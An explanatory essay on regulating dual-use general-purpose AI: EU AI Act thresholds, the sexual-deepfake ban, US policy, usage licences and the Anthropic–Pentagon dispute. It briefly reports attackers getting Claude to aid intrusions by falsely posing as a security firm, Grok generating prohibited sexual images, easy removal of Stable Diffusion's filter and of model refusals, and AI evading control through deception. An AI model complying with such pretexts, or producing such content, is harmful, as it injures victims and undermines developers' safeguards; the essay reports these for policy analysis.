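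The AI Act gives developers of these models several duties, none of which depends on a stated purpose. They must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the Commission can designate others. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity and test it, including with adversarial attacks.

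The compute threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4 took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Post-training compute also counts and may have pushed the total above the threshold, but the model's abilities would hardly differ between the two amounts.

A firm that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if the modification uses at least about a third as much compute as the original training (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). This threshold misses some of the modifications that matter most for misuse, such as removing an open model's refusals, which takes far less compute.

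A different rule applies when a system's purpose changes. If a recruitment agency takes a general chatbot and sells it as a tool for ranking applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25* and takes on all the associated duties. The chatbot's maker no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must supply documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing.

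The maker does not have this duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies therefore have a reason to put this ban in their terms, whether or not they expect customers to obey it. The agency would then be responsible for a model it knows little about, although another part of the article requires high-risk providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on sharing information.

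The rule does not apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The dates below come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament's *AI Act* and the Commission:

| Rule | Application date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
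| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including the change-of-purpose rule | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, then, the rules on models are in force, but most of those that depend on a high-risk purpose are not.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission's original November 2025 proposal for the July changes did not ban sexual deepfakes. The following month, Grok began to produce sexualised pictures of real people in large numbers, and calls for new protections followed, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* recounts. By March, both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had added a ban to their versions.

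The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final wording of the ban, which covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling or releasing a system made for either purpose. A provider also breaks it if a system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. *Deployers*, the people and organisations that use AI systems in their work, break it only if they use a system in order to make such material. Fines for prohibited practices under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

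This could apply to an ordinary photo editor in which users select part of a picture and type what should replace it. The company advertises it for holiday photos, so abuse isn't its intended purpose. But after people used Grok to undress others in photos, nobody could plausibly call it unforeseeable that some users will try the same here. If a simple request works repeatedly, the outcome is also reproducible, and the company needs safeguards.

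The introductory notes to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list some possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The ban itself requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter, but neither passage gives a number. A regulator might accept the 0.52% failure rate from OpenAI's tests of its image editor as the best available, but at that rate a million attempts would still produce about 5,200 forbidden images.

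The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, including ways around its filters. Since it can't check consent from a photo, the safest policy is to refuse all edits that undress real people. Even then, the ban does not cover everything a victim might object to:

| Request to the editor | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Remove a colleague's clothes without consent | Yes |
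| Put a colleague in a bikini without consent | No, if no intimate parts are exposed |
| Brighten an existing nude photo | No |
| Draw a nude of an invented adult | No |
| Simulate surgery on a consenting patient's body | No |

Grok became notorious for editing pictures of people to show them in bikinis. The regulation's list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, so the ban would cover some of these pictures, but the notes exclude partial nudity that reveals none of the listed parts. A large share of the images counted in January may therefore fall outside the ban, although privacy law or national criminal law may still cover them.

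The ban also does not cover many of the people who make the pictures. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity", so a pupil who uses an AI editor at home to make a fake nude of a classmate does not break this rule. The regulation leaves such cases to other laws and puts most of the responsibility on the company that supplied the editor, which is also best placed to block the request.

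Open-weight models are harder to fit into these rules. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, argued during the negotiations that providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others get around them (AlgorithmWatch (2026)). The final version partly reflects this by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. But it does not define a "significant technical modification". Users of the original Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by making a small change to the code, which hardly seems significant. Retraining the model on pornography might be significant, but other people could then download the retrained model and use it without any technical work.

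### The American definition of dual use

The United States briefly had a definition based on dangerous abilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

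A model met the American order's definition of dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Under the EU's deepfake ban, by contrast, adequate safeguards make a general-purpose editor lawful. The American order required developers to report on their dual-use models' training, security and test results, but it did not forbid anyone to release such a model. The reporting requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

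The size requirement soon looked dated as small models caught up with larger ones. A model with 8 billion parameters, such as the smaller Llama 3, would have fallen outside the definition regardless of its capabilities.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the order that replaced it three days later had no equivalent definition. Federal policy has since relied more on voluntary testing and the terms of government contracts. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It asked the center to test commercial models, with their developers' agreement, for risks such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A California law passed that year uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The armed forces have moved towards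 accepting any lawful use.

### Usage policies and open-weight licences

Developers also write their own rules about use. A company that runs a closed model can enforce them because it sees the requests and can close accounts, but often only after some harm is done. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude complied after the attackers falsely told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic banned the accounts under its usage policy as it found them.

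Companies can also change their rules or fail to apply them. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept one on developing weapons. Grok produced sexualised content depicting children even though xAI's policy already prohibited it.

Developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models, so they depend on others to report breaches of the licence. They also can't take back copies that people have downloaded. The original licence for Stable Diffusion let anyone use and modify the model but prohibited, among other things, spreading false information "with the purpose of harming others". Anyone who passed the model on had to include the same restrictions. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a person who gets a copy from someone else and never accepts the licence may not be bound by it.

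Developers often drop a model's licence restrictions when they build it into an application. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced the licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model was built into an application, the project removed restrictive clauses by adopting a more permissive licence. This shows that developers neglect the terms, but it doesn't show that users then did what the terms forbid.

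In at least one documented case, a ban on military use did not prevent it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, whose terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised. Days later, it made an exception to the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

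A government customer is harder to restrict than an anonymous hacker because it can retaliate openly. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Anthropic's Claude on an internal platform. The department objected to terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and wanted to replace them with permission for "all lawful uses" (SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026)).

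Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In early March he declared that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

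Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. By contrast, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the armed forces can't plan operations around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked a government-wide ban and an order telling military contractors not to do business with the company. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

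On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. At the hearing, one judge in the majority had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That worry applies to any large model, with or without contractual limits, because no supplier can predict everything its product will do.

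Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, only one of the two designations stands. Anthropic kept its limits but says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, a loss that may discourage other suppliers from setting similar terms.

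### Regulating uses or regulating capabilities

Laws about uses target harm directly. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster writes the email by hand or with a model, and a law against it does not restrict honest office workers. A hospital or employer also knows far more than a model's developer about who its decisions will affect. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties among developers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to principles including control and foreseeability, which would put some of the burden on whoever chose the use.

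Laws based on intended purpose mostly work by punishing people after the misuse has happened. That may be enough for a misleading advertisement, but not for an engineered virus or an attack by a foreign government that no court can reach. If an open-weight model has the dangerous ability, the authorities can't withdraw the model once they discover the misuse.

Rules based on a model's capabilities can take effect earlier than rules based on its intended purpose. Every user depends on the few companies able to train such models, and those companies can test for dangerous skills before release without knowing what anyone intends. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could write working exploits and gave defenders early access to the model. If Anthropic had waited for evidence of misuse, attackers might have had the model as early as defenders did.

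But a law needs a definition of the dangerous capability. Limits on compute or model size are easy to apply but soon become outdated, and direct tests can miss skills that a model has. Even with an accurate test, lawmakers would still have to decide what to forbid. A strict limit on writing exploits would restrict much of the work that finds and fixes software flaws, and so weaken the defenders it was meant to protect.
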